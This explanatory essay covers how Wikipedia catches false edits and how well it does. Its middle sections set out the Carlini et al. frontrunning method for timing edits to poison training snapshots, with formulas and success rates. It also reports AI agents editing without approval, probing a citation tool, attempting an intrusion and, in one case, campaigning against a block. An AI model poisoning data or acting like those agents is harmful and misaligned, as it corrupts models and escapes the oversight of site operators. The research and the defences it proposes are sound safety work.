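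Automoderator, a Foundation tool that reverts edits without human approval, uses a simpler model from this family that does not depend on the language of the text. Each edition chooses whether to use the tool and sets its own threshold for reverting edits. Turkish Wikipedia's threshold is about 0.985, according to Chris Albon, who worked on such tools at the Foundation. He said the tool was meant to remove things like swear words so that volunteers don't have to. In November 2025 the Foundation gave editions the option of using the multilingual model instead, according to a notice on its task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator.

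Another page on Wikimedia Phabricator estimates that about 1% of Automoderator's reverts are mistakes at the setting discussed there. This is a share of reverts, so the comparable figure for ClueBot NG is the 3% in the table, not its 0.1% limit. Like ClueBot NG, Automoderator limits its mistakes by leaving doubtful cases to people. Its published code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* shows that it also ignores newly created pages, so it doesn't score an invented article.

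### Patrollers and watchlists

Volunteers called patrollers work through a live list of recent changes. Trokhymovych and colleagues noted that people edit about 16 pages per second across all editions, or nearly 1.4 million a day. Nobody can read them all, so patrollers filter the list, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *CRS* describes a plan to let them filter it by revert risk. Filtering by risk directs attention to the edits most likely to be bad, but it moves a plausible change with a low score further down a list that few people finish.

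Patrollers mostly have only seconds to spend on each edit and no special knowledge of its subject, so they recognise an insult immediately but are unlikely to look up a newspaper from 1987 to check a source.

Watchlists bring in people who know more about the subject. Any registered editor can put a page on a personal watchlist and see the changes to it. An editor who wrote the paragraph about the fire might remember the number of deaths and revert the change. This protection is very uneven, since a president's article may have thousands of watchers and Corbel's may have none. Wikipedia hides the exact number of watchers when it is below 30 to avoid pointing vandals to neglected pages. A watchlist also helps only while its owner is active, and the page doesn't show when an editor who was watching it has quit.

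### Protected pages and review before publication

If a page is repeatedly vandalized, an administrator can restrict who may edit it. On English Wikipedia, semi-protection blocks edits from people without an account and from accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A stricter level requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has made at least 500 edits. Under full protection, only administrators can edit.

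Protection works well against people acting on impulse, but a patient editor can get past it by waiting four days and making ten minor edits. Administrators usually protect a page only after trouble has started, so a quiet page like Corbel's remains open. Protecting every page would end the open editing that the encyclopedia depends on, including for most of its corrections.

On some editions of Wikipedia, editors review changes before general readers see them. On German Wikipedia, a newcomer's edit stays hidden from logged-out readers until a more experienced editor approves it. English Wikipedia does this only on selected pages. Reviewers are mainly expected to keep out obvious vandalism, and their approval doesn't mean that anyone has checked the facts. Review may also protect training data less than it protects readers. A pending edit is still the newest revision of the page, so a dataset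 builder who takes the newest revision may get text that logged-out readers cannot yet see.

### How long falsehoods last

Researchers have tested these defences by planting errors. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, put 13 errors into Wikipedia, and editors removed all of them within hours. The test was weaker than it seemed because he had made all the changes as a single user, so an editor who caught one error could find the others in that user's list of contributions.

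P. D. Magnus, a philosopher, designed a harder test in *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He added 36 false claims to articles about dead philosophers, a few at a time and from different network addresses. Editors dealt with between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, the period in which patrollers are most likely to see an edit, and Magnus then removed the rest himself. The sample is small, and the test doesn't show how many claims would have survived for a month or a year. The Corbel edit is probably harder to notice than Magnus's new, unsourced statements, because it alters one word in a sentence that already has a footnote.

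For longer periods, the best evidence comes from whole articles that people invented. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec (2016) collected more than 20,000 articles that editors of English Wikipedia had marked as hoaxes. Editors caught about 90% of them within an hour, but only about 92% were gone after a day and 96% after a month. Roughly 1%, or some 200 articles, lasted for more than a year, long enough to appear in about a dozen monthly snapshots.

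The collection contains only hoaxes that someone eventually found, so the true share that survive for a long time must be higher, by an unknown amount. The researchers also asked people to pick the hoax from pairs of articles, one real and one fake. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to trust articles that were long and looked properly formatted. A program got 86%, partly because it used information that casual readers don't look at, such as the creator's editing history and how other articles linked to the page.

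Honest mistakes also give an idea of what reviewers miss. In late 2025 an editor spent a month using OpenAI's GPT-5 to check each day's featured article on Wikipedia's main page. Volunteers have examined featured articles closely and rated them among the site's best. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that the model flagged 56 possible errors. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, published the results under a headline about errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles. Another headline in the same issue put the number of inconsistent facts on Wikipedia at 80 million or more. Nearly all of these may be accidental. But if an accidental error can survive a formal review by several experienced editors, a deliberate one in an unreviewed article has a good chance of surviving too. The test also suggests a remedy,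 since models can compare statements with sources at a scale that volunteers can't, and current models are considerably better than GPT-5.

### Text from chatbots

The same models make it easy to produce false or slanted text that looks like a proper article. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* reports that Princeton University researchers examined about 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 and found that AI had helped to create about 5% of them. Many of these covered innocuous subjects, but some promoted businesses or political interests.

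English Wikipedia restricted AI-generated text in stages. In August 2025 editors gave administrators the power to delete the clearest cases without the usual week of discussion. A guideline of November 24, 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, ruled out using language models to generate new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting text in existing articles. They approved the change by 40 votes to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Stealth Optional's *Wikipedia Has Banned the Use of AI-Generated Text* describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, under separate guidelines.

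Enforcing this is difficult because the text alone is weak evidence that a model wrote it. *WETBench* (2025) tested widely available detectors on typical Wikipedia editing tasks. On introductory paragraphs in English, three of them averaged between 51% and 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on the specific task do much better. In *TSM-Bench* (2026), they mostly scored around 0.9 on summaries, while the others ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Even 0.9 would be far too low for automatic reverts, for the same reason that ClueBot NG has such a cautious threshold.

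Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, uses Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to decide what a person should check. Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles that participants had written since 2022, according to a summary of *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Invented references were fairly rare in the flagged articles. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real source that did not support it. Staff moved some of the articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and recommended some for deletion. Wiki Education reported that the detector raised 1,406 alerts about participants' work in the second half of 2025, of which only 314 concerned live articles.

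Wiki Education explains in a later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, that it uses the detector because flagged text is likely to fail a check against its sources. That check is the slow part. A real footnote after a false sentence reassures patrollers, and the usual cleaning for a training corpus then removes the footnote and keeps the sentence.

### Unapproved bots and OpenAI's agents

Wikipedia's rules on bots are older than its rules on AI text. Anyone who wants to run a program that edits on its own must disclose it and get the community's approval, as ClueBot NG's developers did. In early 2026 volunteers blocked an account called TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot after noticing that it was an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. The account's name had made it easy to suspect. The agent then published blog posts protesting the decision, according to Particle News' *Wikipedia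 blocks AI agent as editors enforce new ban*. Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, confirmed that he ran the account. He called the ban an overreaction but conceded that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the ban, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

A larger case had no such helpful operator. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents it believes OpenAI ran had edited its wikis without anyone seeking approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation thinks were potentially malicious attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites.

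The Foundation also found failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool it hosts, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record, a news site, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

On this evidence, the agents did not put false statements into the encyclopedia. A pipeline that keeps only articles would also have discarded their sandbox tests. The Foundation still warned that agents might make misleading edits at scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, was also concerned about how much effort it took to investigate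 the activity and trace it to an operator. She asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

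## Timing an edit to enter a training snapshot

Frontrunning, or making an edit just before a snapshot, works only if an attacker can predict when the Wikimedia Foundation will copy the page. Carlini and colleagues showed that in 2021 and 2022 an outsider could predict this time for a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. They cautiously estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The Foundation has since built a new system for making snapshots, but its public plans include neither of the two defences the researchers proposed.

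The researchers worked from downloaded snapshots and public edit histories and made no edits. Planting false text and seeing how long it lasted would have been the most accurate test, but they considered that unethical. They reported the vulnerability to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

### A predictable copying order

In 2022 the Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, which took nearly a day each time. The software divided the articles into blocks by identification number and ran several copying jobs at once, each going through its own block from the lowest number to the highest. It could therefore copy two articles many hours apart for the same snapshot. An edit at noon might be too late for one article even though an edit at six in the evening was in time for another.

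Knowing the date of the snapshot was therefore not enough. But the order stayed the same and the pace hardly changed, so an article that came up nine hours into one snapshot would come up about nine hours into the next. The Foundation also published live progress reports that showed when each snapshot had started. If the new snapshot starts at t₀, the previous one started at s₀, and the software copied the article at time s in that previous snapshot, the predicted time is

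t ≈ t₀ + (s − s₀).

The Foundation did not publish s, the time at which the software copied each article, so the researchers inferred it. They compared each page's history, which gives the time of every edit, with the edits in the snapshot. If the last edit to the Corbel article in the snapshot dates from May 28 and the first one missing from it dates from June 4, the software copied the article between those dates. Neighbouring articles narrow the range, because the software copied articles in numerical order and some neighbours will have been edited shortly before or after they were copied. The maximum error in the researchers' estimates of s averaged 27 minutes.

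Predicting the next snapshot added a second error. The copying sped up slightly over time, so articles tended to be copied a little earlier than predicted. Most predictions were still within about 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed. They added the two errors together and concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copying.

Even a forecast this rough would greatly improve the odds for a crude edit. If it narrows the copying down to a single hour, an insult that stands for five minutes of that hour has a one in 12 chance of being copied, compared with about one in 4,300 if it is made at a random time, even with two snapshots a month.

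### How long it takes to revert an edit

The researchers then measured how long an attacker could expect an edit to last. They identified reverts among all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by searching the edit summaries for words that editors commonly use when reverting. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and calculated the time between the two. Half of the reverts came within about five minutes and 90% within a day. Roughly 35% took more than half an hour, and 32% took more than an hour.

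An edit that survived the first half hour usually survived the second as well, because bots and patrollers make most of their reverts within minutes. Vandalism typically lasts a few minutes before it is reverted, but slow reverts raise the average to 2.5 hours.

These figures cover more than vandalism, since editors also revert honest mistakes and changes they disagree with. Editors probably remove insults faster than the figures suggest. However, the researchers' assumption that a revert undoes only the preceding edit can make removal look faster than it was. If a vandal alters a page, someone else fixes a comma an hour later, and a third person then reverts both, the method counts only the time since the comma was fixed. False statements that nobody reverted do not appear in the data.

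### The estimate of 6.5%

A timed edit can fail in two ways. If it is too late, the software has already copied the article, and if it is too early, a volunteer may revert it before the copying. The researchers assumed that the attacker would shift every edit by the same amount, a, from the predicted time. They estimated the share of edits that would get into the snapshot as

A(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ) sᵢ

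where n is the number of articles and rᵢ is the probability that someone reverts the edit to article i before the copying. The term sᵢ is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it is too late. A(a) is therefore the average chance of success over all articles. Moving the edits earlier means that more of them are in time, but it also gives volunteers longer to revert them. The researchers tried a range of values for a, and the highest result was 0.065, or 6.5%.

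They deliberately resolved uncertainty against the attacker. They knew only a range of times in which each article was copied, so they counted an edit only if it was made by the start of that range and lasted until the end. Suppose the range for Corbel runs from 2:00 to 2:30. An edit made at 2:00 would have to last 30 minutes. About 35% of the reverted edits lasted that long, so it would count as 0.35. An edit made at 2:10 would count as zero, although it would have been in time if the software had copied the page at 2:20.

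Even for a cautious estimate, 6.5% looks low given how long reverts took. About 10% of reverts took more than a day, so an edit made a full day early would be in time for practically every article and would still have roughly a 10% chance of being there when the article was copied. Carlini and colleagues do not explain the difference, so 6.5% is better treated as a minimum than as a best guess.

The calculation also leaves out limits on how fast one person can edit and the blocks that administrators would impose. To alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to try to edit every article, and there are now more than seven million. The whole site received about 174,000 edits on March 15, 2026, according to *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (xcollazo, 2026), a set of queries that a Wikimedia engineer ran on the edit history. The attacker would therefore have to make as many edits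 in about a day as the site normally gets in six weeks. The researchers thought that such limits would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%. When the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, its reviewers also wanted more discussion of whether large-scale poisoning was feasible.

The estimate also omits repeated attempts, which makes it too low. A persistent attacker could restore the edit after each revert. Few attackers would need to alter so many articles. In experiments, a backdoor takes a few hundred documents, and Corbel would be satisfied with one sentence. At 6.5%, one timed edit to a single article had at least about one chance in 15 of getting into the snapshot, which someone with modest aims might find worth trying.

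### Other language editions

The researchers repeated the analysis for the 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset that developers often used for multilingual models. In 22 of them, a timed edit was more likely to succeed than in English. The estimated chance of success ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers attributed the greater exposure of small editions mostly to better predictions of when an article will be copied, rather than to having fewer volunteers. A small edition takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for error, and it changes less between snapshots, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had estimates close to the English one.

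The lowest estimates are weak evidence of safety. In an edition with little editing, there are fewer edits to show when the software copied each article, so the range of possible times is wide. The method resolves that uncertainty against the attacker, which lowers the estimate. This produced very low figures for Slovak and Slovenian, among others. The revert times are also rougher than for English. None of the researchers was an active editor of any edition, and they built each language's list of words that mark a revert from samples of edit summaries.

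Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Developers now have far more web text available, at least in the larger languages.

### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, both of which require an edit to survive longer to enter a snapshot. One is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker would still know the day an article would be copied, but not the hour, and would have to keep the false text on the page for up to the entire time the copying takes to be sure of success.

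The chance that an edit is on the page at a random moment in those 24 hours is the number of hours it stands divided by 24. At the average of 2.5 hours, that is about 10%, so random order would protect about 90% of articles. The true share protected is probably somewhat smaller, because the average looks too low. If a tenth of reverts take more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves at most 0.1 hours for all the others.

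The 10% of articles that remain exposed is more than the 6.5% that the researchers thought an attacker could reach without the defence. This doesn't mean that random order would make matters worse, because the 6.5% is a minimum that depends on how well the researchers could predict the copying. An attacker with a better forecast could do much better against a fixed order, since an edit made one minute before the copying would nearly always get in, but no forecast would help against a random order. The estimate of 90% assumes that the attacker doesn't put the edit back after each revert, perhaps from several accounts.

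The other defence is a holding period. The Foundation would copy each article as usual but wait before publishing the copy. If a trusted volunteer reverted or corrected something in the live article during that time, the software would make the same change in the held copy. It would ignore changes by anyone else, so that an attacker couldn't use the holding period to remove true statements or undo the corrections.

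About half of the edits that volunteers eventually revert are reverted within five minutes, and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes before including an edit in a snapshot would therefore cut the share of these edits that remain from about 50% to 10%. A monthly snapshot would lose little by being a day older. Deciding which editors to trust would be harder, because Wikipedia has several hundred editions, some with only a handful of active editors.

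Both defences work only against edits that someone notices quickly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could choose articles with little activity or editions with few moderators, or make changes that look valid to a human reviewer. The false number at Corbel looks valid, so it could enter snapshots whatever the order of the articles, and no trusted volunteer would have corrected it by the end of the holding period.

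### Newer revert times

A larger measurement suggests that fewer bad edits might be caught within a day than Carlini and colleagues thought. In May 2026, xcollazo analysed 467 million reverted edits from the full history of all the Foundation's wikis to design an internal database. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike* shows that only 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours, while 13% took more than a year.

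A colleague replied that many of the late reverts were not reverts. The software compares fingerprints of a page's text and records a revert whenever the text matches an earlier version. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* (2026) explains that moving or protecting a page adds a revision with unchanged text, which the software wrongly records as a revert. On one page, a deleted revision had caused the software to mark three months of edits as reverted. In a sample from English Wikipedia, half of the reverts recorded more than 48 hours after an edit were false.

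The colleague then counted only edits that carry a tag for reverted edits, which Wikipedia's software has added since 2020. This raised the share reverted within 48 hours to 70% for all wikis and 78% for Wikipedias alone. The share reverted within one day can therefore be at most 78%, compared with 90% in the earlier study. Part of the gap is probably because Carlini and colleagues matched each revert only with the edit just before it, whereas the tag can cover up to 15 earlier edits, some of them much older.

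For deliberate damage, the earlier figure may still be more accurate. The same colleague pointed out that volunteers who revert an edit after a long time usually do so because the rules or circumstances have changed. On Wiktionary, the Foundation's dictionary, they removed large numbers of links to other languages years after adding them, because Wikidata now handled those links. Nobody had done anything wrong, but these removals appear in the data as very slow reverts.

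Among the tagged edits on Wikipedias, about 12% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit they undid. Those edits were on the page at the turn of the month, which is about when the Foundation now makes its snapshots. By this measure, a similar share of the edits that volunteers eventually revert would get into a snapshot without any deliberate timing. Many of these edits are harmless, but they would also include a subtle falsehood that someone finds after six weeks.

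### How Wikimedia makes snapshots now

The Foundation began work on a new system for producing snapshots in 2023. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* (2023) describes a design in which each change to a page goes into a continuous stream of records that updates a large central table. A separate program writes the snapshot files from the table, with a target delay of at most two days. By 2025, a table held the current revision of every page on every wiki, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The Foundation updates it daily, processing about 25 terabytes of data each time. Another program periodically compares the stored revisions with the wikis' own databases and repairs any that are missing or differ, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Because this program checks only that the table matches the wiki, it would also restore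 a false death toll that the table had missed.

On January 12, 2026, the Foundation decided to publish the new files alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The snapshot due on January 20 never started, which surprised some users because the Foundation had not announced the change. A reply to a bot operator's complaint in The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem* (2026) confirmed that the remaining run is on the 1st of the month.

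The old system is still available, although the Wikimedia Foundation's download page now marks its main text files as deprecated and directs users to the new ones. In January, the developers said they had no plan to remove one widely used file, which contains the articles and templates without the talk pages. The new system has no direct equivalent of this file. Dataset builders may therefore be using either system, and the paper's measurements apply only to the old one. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of the new files.

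Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) explains that the developers built the new system to make snapshots more reliable and to retire the old one. Their published plans mention neither random order nor a holding period. Dropping the mid-month snapshot halved the opportunities for a timed edit, but the date of the remaining snapshot is public. Reading from a central table does not solve the problem either, because any system that takes the latest revision at a predictable time favours an edit made shortly before.

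Some features of the present system resemble defences but do not work as defences. The target of up to two days between a change and the finished file would leave time for a holding period, but the plans do not provide for corrections during it. Wikimedia also offers an experimental file of recent changes that leaves out the latest 12 hours of edits. The file contains all the remaining new revisions since the previous file, including those that volunteers have since reverted, so a user who wants only good text still has to separate it from the bad.

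The new files also come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the code, and a different result means the file has changed since the Foundation made it. Checksums don't stop the attack on Wikipedia, because the false text is already in the file when the Foundation computes the checksum. The reviewers of the 2024 paper had objected that its attacks work only where such standard protections are missing. That objection does apply to the paper's other attack, on image collections whose files can change after a builder has listed them.

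No frontrunning attack on Wikipedia is publicly known. Carlini and colleagues knew of no attack that had poisoned any web-scale dataset. They searched two image collections for signs that someone had bought expired web addresses to replace the pictures, and found nothing malicious. They did not search Wikipedia for attacks, and the evidence there would be harder to interpret. Vandals edit at all hours, so every snapshot includes some bad edits by chance, and a single edit timed to enter the snapshot looks the same as one of these.

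In the 2026 data, more than a million edits to English Wikipedia from earlier months appeared to have been reverted at once on April 1. The engineer who found the spike suspected a mass revert and recommended an investigation. A bug seems more likely, because April 1 falls at the edge of the March data and a colleague had traced many false reverts to incomplete records at the edges of snapshots.

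## Tracing edits to governments, legislatures and companies by network address

The timing of an edit rarely shows who was behind it, but the editor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is often a better clue. For most of Wikipedia's existence, the page history showed this address in place of a user name when someone edited without logging in. Journalists, programmers and volunteers used these addresses to trace edits to parliaments, ministries and companies. English Wikipedia stopped showing the public the IP addresses behind new edits on November 4, 2025.

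### From an address to an organisation

People who write for Wikipedia keep the copyright in their text, so the site has to credit them. It credited people without a user name by their network address, as a Wikimedia Foundation employee explained in The Signpost in 2020. Volunteers also came to rely on these addresses when dealing with vandalism, spam and slanted editing.

Large organisations often hold blocks of addresses, and public registries list the holder of each block. Suppose Corbel Dyeworks holds the block from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. If the employee had changed "fourteen" to "four" in 2007 from an office computer, without logging in, the page history might have shown the edit under 203.0.113.77. That address is in Corbel's block, so anyone who looked it up would have found the company's name. An edit from the employee's home would probably have shown an address belonging to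 an internet provider, which doesn't publish its customers' names.

An employee who logged in would have left only a user name, so tracing edits by network address worked best on people who were careless or saw no reason to hide.

### Congressional staff in 2006

In January 2006 The Sun, a newspaper in Lowell, Massachusetts, reported that an intern for Representative Marty Meehan had replaced the text of his Wikipedia article with a biography written by his staff. The change removed a mention of his old promise to serve only four terms. He was in his seventh term by then, according to a press report quoted by TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law. Meehan's chief of staff said he had authorised the edit.

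Volunteers then searched for other edits from addresses belonging to the House and the Senate, and found more than a thousand. They judged most to be in good faith. The exceptions included edits from Senator Joe Biden's office that removed or reworded passages about alleged plagiarism. A spokesman said the office had wanted to make the article fairer and more accurate. Wikipedia briefly blocked some Capitol Hill addresses from editing.

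Later that year, the office of Representative Gil Gutknecht twice tried to replace a 128-word passage with 315 words from his official biography. Most of the old passage was about his 1995 promise to leave Congress after 12 years. The office made the first attempt in July from an account called Gutknecht01, and received a notice about Wikipedia's rules on editing articles about oneself. It made the second attempt in August without an account, but anyone who looked up the edit's network address could connect it to Congress.

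### WikiScanner

Virgil Griffith, a 24-year-old programmer about to start graduate school, got the idea for a much larger search from news of the congressional edits, according to ABC News' *New Tool Exposes Edits in Wikipedia*. In August 2007 he released WikiScanner, a website that linked edits to organisations.

Griffith started from a public Wikipedia dump, the same kind of file that dataset builders now download. He extracted the edits made by people who had not logged in, about 34 million between February 7, 2002, and August 4, 2007. He looked up each edit's IP address in IP2Location, a database that lists the holders of address blocks. He counted 187,529 organisations with at least one edit.

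WikiScanner let anyone start with a company's name and read the edits made from its network. Previously, an investigator usually had to notice a suspicious edit and then look up its address. Wired, which broke the story, invited readers to vote on the most shameful examples, and they sent in hundreds within a week.

Someone on the network of Diebold's election systems division cut large sections about security experts' doubts over the company's voting machines. The text was later restored. An edit from Wal-Mart's network was subtler. It removed a statement, cited to the journalist Greg Palast, that Wal-Mart paid about 20% less than other retailers. The replacement said that Wal-Mart's average wage was almost double the federal minimum, and cited Wal-Mart. Both statements could be true, so checking the new figure would not have exposed the problem. Editors who knew the edit came from Wal-Mart's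 network had a reason to ask why one comparison had replaced the other.

Such edits were exceptions. Wired called most of the edits it saw fairly innocuous, and ABC News noted that many corrected spelling or obvious mistakes. Others were pranks, such as when someone at the Canadian House of Commons changed Paul Martin from the country's "21st" prime minister to its "worst". More than 10,000 edits came from Canadian government networks, a total that includes pranks and minor corrections as well as any self-serving edits.

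WikiScanner cost several thousand dollars a month to run, and Griffith took it down. He and several students released new versions in 2008, but nobody maintained them after that summer.

### Bots that posted edits as they happened

WikiScanner covered only edits made before its copy of Wikipedia was made. In July 2014 Tom Scott, a British internet personality, set up a Twitter account that automatically posted any Wikipedia edit from two addresses known to belong to the UK Parliament. At first the account posted nothing. According to The Signpost, Scott said an insider had told him Parliament's addresses had changed. A tracker that uses an outdated address list can miss all of an organisation's edits.

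Ed Summers, a software developer at the Library of Congress, built a similar account called CongressEdits. According to The Wikipedian's *What Happened to CongressEdits?*, the US Congress has about 30 known address ranges containing thousands of possible addresses, so Summers used a list from GovTrack.us, a group that promotes open government. He published his code for others to adapt.

*Keeping Ottawa Honest—One Tweet at a Time?* (Ford, Dubois and Puschmann, 2016) describes how the bot worked. It followed Wikipedia's live feed of edits and compared each network address with its list of institutions' addresses. When it found a match, it posted the page title, the institution's name and a link to the before-and-after comparison. By 2016 there were at least 81 such bots, covering countries from Norway to South Africa. The Canadian one posted more than 24,000 edits in under two years.

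CongressEdits improved on WikiScanner mainly in speed. On December 9 and 10, 2014, someone using a US Senate network address edited the article on the Senate's report about CIA torture, removing a phrase that described "enhanced interrogation techniques" as a euphemism for torture. The edit summary was "removing bias". CongressEdits posted the changes, and editors soon restored the phrase.

Publicity may also have changed how people behaved, but it is unclear whether it encouraged or discouraged manipulation. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested that the bot gave office pranksters an audience. Daniel Schuman, a campaigner for open government, told The Wikipedian that it discouraged people from editing articles about themselves. Columbia Journalism Review expected staff to start editing from outside the office, and Ford and colleagues saw signs that government employees were already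 turning to less visible methods. A fall in the number of edits a bot posted could therefore mean either that there was less manipulation or that people were hiding it better.

### The MH17 edit, step by step

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The next morning, someone using an IP address in Kyiv edited a list of civil aviation accidents on Russian Wikipedia to blame "terrorists" of the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic and say they had received their Buk missiles from Russia. Less than an hour later, someone using a Moscow IP address replaced this with "The plane was shot down by Ukrainian soldiers", according to Global Voices (2014), an international news site.

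A bot called RuGovEdits, modelled on CongressEdits, compared edits with a list of Russian state network addresses that, according to The Independent, came from public sources. The Moscow address matched VGTRK, Russia's state television and radio company, and the bot posted that VGTRK had edited the article.

The page history shows what changed and when, and the list connects the address to VGTRK, provided the list was accurate and up to date. Together they support the conclusion that someone on the broadcaster's network replaced one account of the crash with another. The match is equally consistent with an instruction from a manager and an employee acting alone. The bot's post went further by naming the company itself as the editor, and The Independent went further still by reporting that Russian government agencies stood accused.

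The Kyiv edit received less scrutiny because RuGovEdits' list covered only Russian state bodies. If that edit had come from a Ukrainian ministry, the bot would not have reported it.

The address also doesn't show which version was true. Years of investigation into the crash led a Dutch court to conclude in 2022 that a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory had destroyed the aircraft, so the text from VGTRK's network was false.

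*Latest posts by Kevin Rothrock from July, 2014* (Rothrock, 2014) reports that someone using a computer at the FSO, the Russian agency that guards senior officials, revised the German article on flight MH17. This second match adds a little to the case for an organised effort, because edits from two state bodies to articles about the same event look less like chance than edits from one. But MH17 was the biggest news story of that week, and Russian state bodies employ many people who might have edited on their own initiative.

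The overall number of edits is even weaker evidence of manipulation. Global Voices' *Stories from RuNet Echo from July, 2014* (2014) reported that Russian state addresses had made almost 7,000 anonymous edits over ten years, or about two a day. The Canadian bot reported more than 30 a day. The two lists may not cover comparable institutions, but few people would conclude from these counts that Canada's government was trying harder to manipulate Wikipedia.

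### The network, the person and the order

Griffith acknowledged the limits of his method, writing that if an edit came during working hours, one could reasonably assume that the person was either an agent of the company or a guest with access to its network. Journalists, tourists and lobbyists can use the network at the US Capitol, for example, and the Vatican Library has terminals for visiting readers. An intruder who has broken into a network will also appear under its address.

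People sometimes dispute which network an edit came from. In August 2007, Australian newspapers used WikiScanner to attribute 126 edits to the prime minister's department. Some of the edits had removed potentially damaging details from articles about the government. The department's head said the edits came from another customer of the same internet provider. Providers can reassign addresses, so a registry entry from 2007 may not identify who used an address in 2005.

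The case that ended the Twitter bot CongressEdits shows that a network address may not identify the person who made an edit. In September 2018, during the Supreme Court confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, someone on the congressional network added Republican senators' home addresses and phone numbers to their Wikipedia articles. The bot reposted the edits to more than 60,000 followers. Twitter suspended it, reinstated it, and suspended it permanently after it reposted senators' personal information again. Within days, police arrested a former Democratic staff member, who was later sentenced to four years in prison. The edits came from Congress's own network but targeted some of its members, and identifying the editor took a criminal investigation.

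A network address can justify an inquiry, but the firmest attributions came from admissions. Meehan's chief of staff said that he had authorised the edit, which settled who made the change and whether the office had approved it. In 2007 the press secretary of Representative David Davis denied, then admitted, using an office computer to delete passages about political donations to Davis and another politician.

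Investigators could also easily miss edits, because WikiScanner and the bots tracked only those made by people who were not logged in. Many news reports in 2007 blurred this distinction and gave readers the impression that any edit was easy to trace, according to The Signpost's *WikiScanner tool creates "minor public relations disasters" for scores of organizations* (2007). WikiScanner would not have linked a company to edits its staff made from a registered account or a café's network.

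The choice of targets introduced another bias. Ford and colleagues argue that the bots, and the journalists who relied on them, presented government editing as bad by default. Reporters are more likely to cover an insult posted from a government building than a civil servant's correction of a date in an article about fisheries law.

### Temporary accounts

The Wikimedia Foundation began planning to hide network addresses around 2019. It launched temporary accounts on 12 wikis in late 2024, according to its *Trust and Safety Product/Temporary Accounts*. The accounts had reached more than a thousand wikis before English Wikipedia, according to Bri, Soni and Oltrepier's *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (2025). Wikidata and Spanish Wikipedia followed on November 12, 2025, according to the Foundation.

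When someone edits without logging in, the software now creates a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-82295-62 and stores a cookie, a small identifying file, in the person's browser. Later edits from that browser appear under the same name for up to 90 days, even if the network address changes. Someone who clears the cookies or switches devices gets a new name at the next edit. To slow vandals, the software allows one address to create at most six temporary accounts in 24 hours, with at least ten minutes between them.

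The strongest argument for the change is safety. A published address can reveal a person's employer or approximate location, and Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts mentions editors who risk political persecution. The tool that exposed VGTRK could endanger someone who adds a documented account of police violence to an article.

In December 2025, 1,155 volunteers on English Wikipedia could still see the addresses, according to Wikipedia's temporary account IP viewer policy. Most were administrators, and the other 330 had obtained a special permission. Applicants for this permission need an account at least six months old, at least 300 edits and a demonstrated need, such as experience in fighting vandalism. Volunteers with access may use the addresses only to investigate or prevent abuse. The software logs each use, and CheckUsers, a small group of volunteers with deeper access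 to account data, can read the log.

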